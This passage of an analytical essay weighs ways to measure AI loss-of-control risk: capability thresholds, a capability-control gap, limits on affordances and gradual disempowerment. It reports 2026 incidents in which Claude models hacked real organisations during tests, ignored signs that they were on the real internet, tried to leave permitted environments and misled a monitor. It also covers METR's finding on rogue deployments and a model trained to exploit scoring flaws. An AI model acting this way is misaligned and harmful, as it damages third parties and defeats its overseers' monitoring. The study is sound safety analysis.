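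| Social drift | Institutions hand decisions to AI and stop needing people | People can reverse fewer decisions, and fewer people can do the work without AI | Keep decision rights, replacements for AI and institutions that can change course | People keep their influence even after AI takes over most essential work |

The single-scale model requires a critical level of capability, which nobody knows how to locate. The model works best if dangerous abilities rise together, because a general score would then show roughly how close a system was to having all of them.

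If abilities rise separately, a general score can miss most of the change in danger. Suppose a system must complete four steps to escape control, and its chances of completing them are 99%, 90%, 90% and 5%. Its chance of completing all four is 4%. Raising the weakest chance to 50% would raise the chance of escape to 40%, although the average of the four would rise only from 71% to 82%. Perfecting the other three steps instead would raise the chance of escape only to 5%.

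### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for particular abilities, not for general capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several companies also have thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. These policies are partial profiles, because they cover a few dangerous abilities and give each its own scale. OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity concerned its hacking ability, not its overall capability.

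Anthropic's policy also takes propensity into account. In February 2026 Anthropic explained that when a model crosses AI R&D-4, its threshold for AI research, the company must identify the most relevant risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them. Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, added regular reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's August 2026 report treats misalignment as a separate threat, alongside automated research and chemical and biological weapons. This threat arises only if a model has both powerful access inside an organisation and a tendency to misuse it.

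Such arguments are hard to make convincingly. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material, found in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion, though it did not find that the risk was high.

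Stix and colleagues object to capability thresholds on more general grounds. Researchers do not agree on which abilities a system needs to escape control, which narrower skills make up those abilities, or how much of each is too much. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system that can operate and spread on its own would need to copy itself to be dangerous.

The thresholds for AI research that Stix and colleagues quote from 2025 also measure different things. Anthropic's would be met if AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Google DeepMind's if AI had already made AI progress substantially faster. A model could meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if a shortage of compute for experiments held research back. A threshold based on observed acceleration also gives no warning before the acceleration begins.

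Separate thresholds usually ignore combinations of abilities as well. A system just below the thresholds for both hacking and persuasion might be more dangerous than one just above the hacking threshold that cannot persuade anyone, because the first system could use either skill where the other skill failed. But a policy cannot easily list every combination, since ten abilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody knows which matter most.

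An evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether a system could carry out a whole harmful project. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and deployment context. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

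METR expected agents to become much better within months at making such deployments robust, so the finding may already be out of date. The companies could also withdraw without public notice and remove confidential details, which limits how much outsiders can check.

### Measuring capability against control

People's ability to control AI can also improve. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore describe a gap between capability and control:

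G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI represents the capabilities of AI systems that could have serious consequences. C_control represents the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap between them widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control.

Sienicki and Sienicki grant that neither quantity has an agreed scalar measure, so they treat the equation as conceptual shorthand. They also warn against judging safety from the direction of change alone, since a widening gap can still leave an adequate safety margin and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along. In their view, even fairly limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions.

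A single gap can also hide mismatches between particular abilities and particular safeguards. Suppose we could score both sides fairly out of ten. An AI system scores 8 for hacking and 3 for persuasion, while its overseers score 9 for stopping hacking and 2 for resisting persuasion. Both average 5.5, so the overall gap is zero, but the overseers are still vulnerable to persuasion. Better protection against hacking would raise their average without fixing this weakness.

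### Limiting what a system can reach

Because so little is settled about dangerous abilities, Stix and colleagues propose acting on three things outside the AI system:

- The deployment context here means only the system's intended use and the environment where people use it. An AI system that transcribes old military documents poses less risk than one that helps choose military targets, though both work for an army.
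- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that the system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a way to send email.
- Permissions are the actions that people have authorised it to take. A system might be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post on it.

They advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and checking whether a failure could spread to other systems. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They also count AI research as high-stakes, because developers have strong incentives to use AI for it, and doing so could set off explosive growth in capability that might cause serious harm.

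A regulator can apply much of this advice without knowing exactly how capable a system is. But Stix and colleagues expect it to become less effective over time. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to give more capable systems more access, because limits on access make those systems less useful. A sufficiently advanced system might also persuade people to relax the limits, or find its own way around them. Capability tests are therefore still needed to find out whether a system can overcome these limits.

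The limits would also have to last. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI has the capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment alone would therefore not remove the danger. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society to this state, and that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control. Their argument is theoretical, includes no probabilities, and depends on safeguards not improving enough to keep the danger in check.

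### The 2026 test incidents

Several incidents show how capability, propensity and setting can combine. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment of the first three.

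Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two problems with the models' behaviour. The September assessment calls these problems biased reasoning (the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue) and recklessness (they were willing to risk harm to complete their tasks).

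The incidents required hacking ability, but differences in ability don't explain why the models behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. An internal research model with roughly the same capabilities stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the test.

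Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions might have helped in this case, since none of the original ones specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Anthropic then built simulated tests to compare its models:

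| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a simulated hacking test | Tried to leave its permitted environment during coding and data work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, so newer models are not necessarily more reckless. The results also suggest that propensity, like capability, is not a single quantity. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to try to leave its environment but far from the most likely to take a severely harmful action. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact percentages, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions, they always said they believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

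A further test used a simplified version of the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July, so that it would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight standard Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its work did so in 38% of runs.

Training choices probably contributed to the behaviour of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It released the version without these exercises because staff found it more usable and its safety results were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave an earlier stage of the model more of this training. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to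 10, while the released model scored 4.1.

The incidents also depended on the setting. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It had also switched off the safeguards used in its public products, as is standard in such tests. Those safeguards include filters against hacking, which would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

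In a separate case, the test setting created the risk, even though nothing was misconfigured. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, as was its normal practice at the time. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

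A model's behaviour can also weaken the safeguards around it. Anthropic's monitor, which reviews records of what models have done, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An analyst can't estimate the risk by multiplying separate probabilities for bad behaviour and failed monitoring, because the behaviour can cause the monitoring to fail.

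These incidents fit the model that combines capability with propensity and deployment context better than they fit a single scale. They are weaker evidence about a true loss of control, because the Claude models in the four incidents pursued the tasks they were given, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. The incidents therefore do not show whether people could stop a system that resisted. A defender of the single scale can also point out that the same recklessness would do more damage in a more capable system, as Anthropic warns.

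### Drift without an incident

The test incidents provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment, in which every system may do what its owner asks. Safety policies mostly don't cover it either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and lists only the sudden kind among the risks that motivate AI companies' usual capability tests. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

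According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the gradual path becomes permanent when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. Delegation alone does not prove this is happening, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions that use it. For example, a power company that lets AI run its grid keeps more control if its engineers regularly practise running the grid without it. If those engineers have all left, the company may still have the legal right to switch the AI off but be unable to do so safely.

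The same drift inside an AI company could make a sudden loss of control more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. A misaligned system might then corrupt the training of its successors. They suggest governments require companies to report where AI makes high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee it, and how the company decides to expand its use. These reports could reveal a loss of oversight that a capability test would miss.

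### Whether uneven abilities make AI safer

If AI's abilities develop unevenly, a system might lack something it needs to escape control. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. METR found that agents could start rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, so a missing ability limited the danger. Anthropic's August risk report also relies on a missing ability. Its central claim is that the company's models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining their oversight.

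But uneven development can also bring danger earlier, because a system might be able to cause a catastrophe while still failing ordinary office tasks. A policy triggered only by human-level performance on every task would then take effect too late.

The number of separate routes to a loss of control partly determines which effect is larger. Suppose each route requires four abilities, and a system at a certain general level has a 50% chance of having each one. If the abilities rise together, the system has either all of them or none, but if they are independent, it might have the right four for one route and not for another.

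| Number of routes | Chance of at least one open route if abilities rise together | Chance if abilities are independent | Chance if abilities are independent but every route requires one shared ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 48% | 37% |
| 20 | 50% | 72% | 47% |

Independent abilities make the system much safer if there is only one route, because it is likely to lack at least one of the four abilities, but more dangerous if there are 20, because it has many chances to have all the abilities that a route requires. If every route also requires the same ability, the risk can't exceed the 50% chance that the system has it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many routes exist or how closely the abilities are linked.

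Avoiding detection and resisting shutdown are plausible shared abilities, because a system that people can quickly find and switch off will usually fail. If they are, developers could make AI much safer by testing for these abilities and trying not to improve them. But this would not protect against harm that continues after people switch the system off, such as the spread of a dangerous virus it had helped to release.

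A missing ability protects people only if the system cannot get it from a person, from another AI or by building a successor that has it. If it can, the protection could end suddenly, because the other abilities would already be in place.

The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Uneven development gives people time to prepare if AI becomes good at detecting flaws and monitoring other systems before it can evade oversight well. It increases the danger if harmful abilities come first, or if defences take longer to put in place. Chan and colleagues expect defence to be able to keep pace with attack in computer security, where AI can speed up both. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to make the vaccine and give it to each patient.
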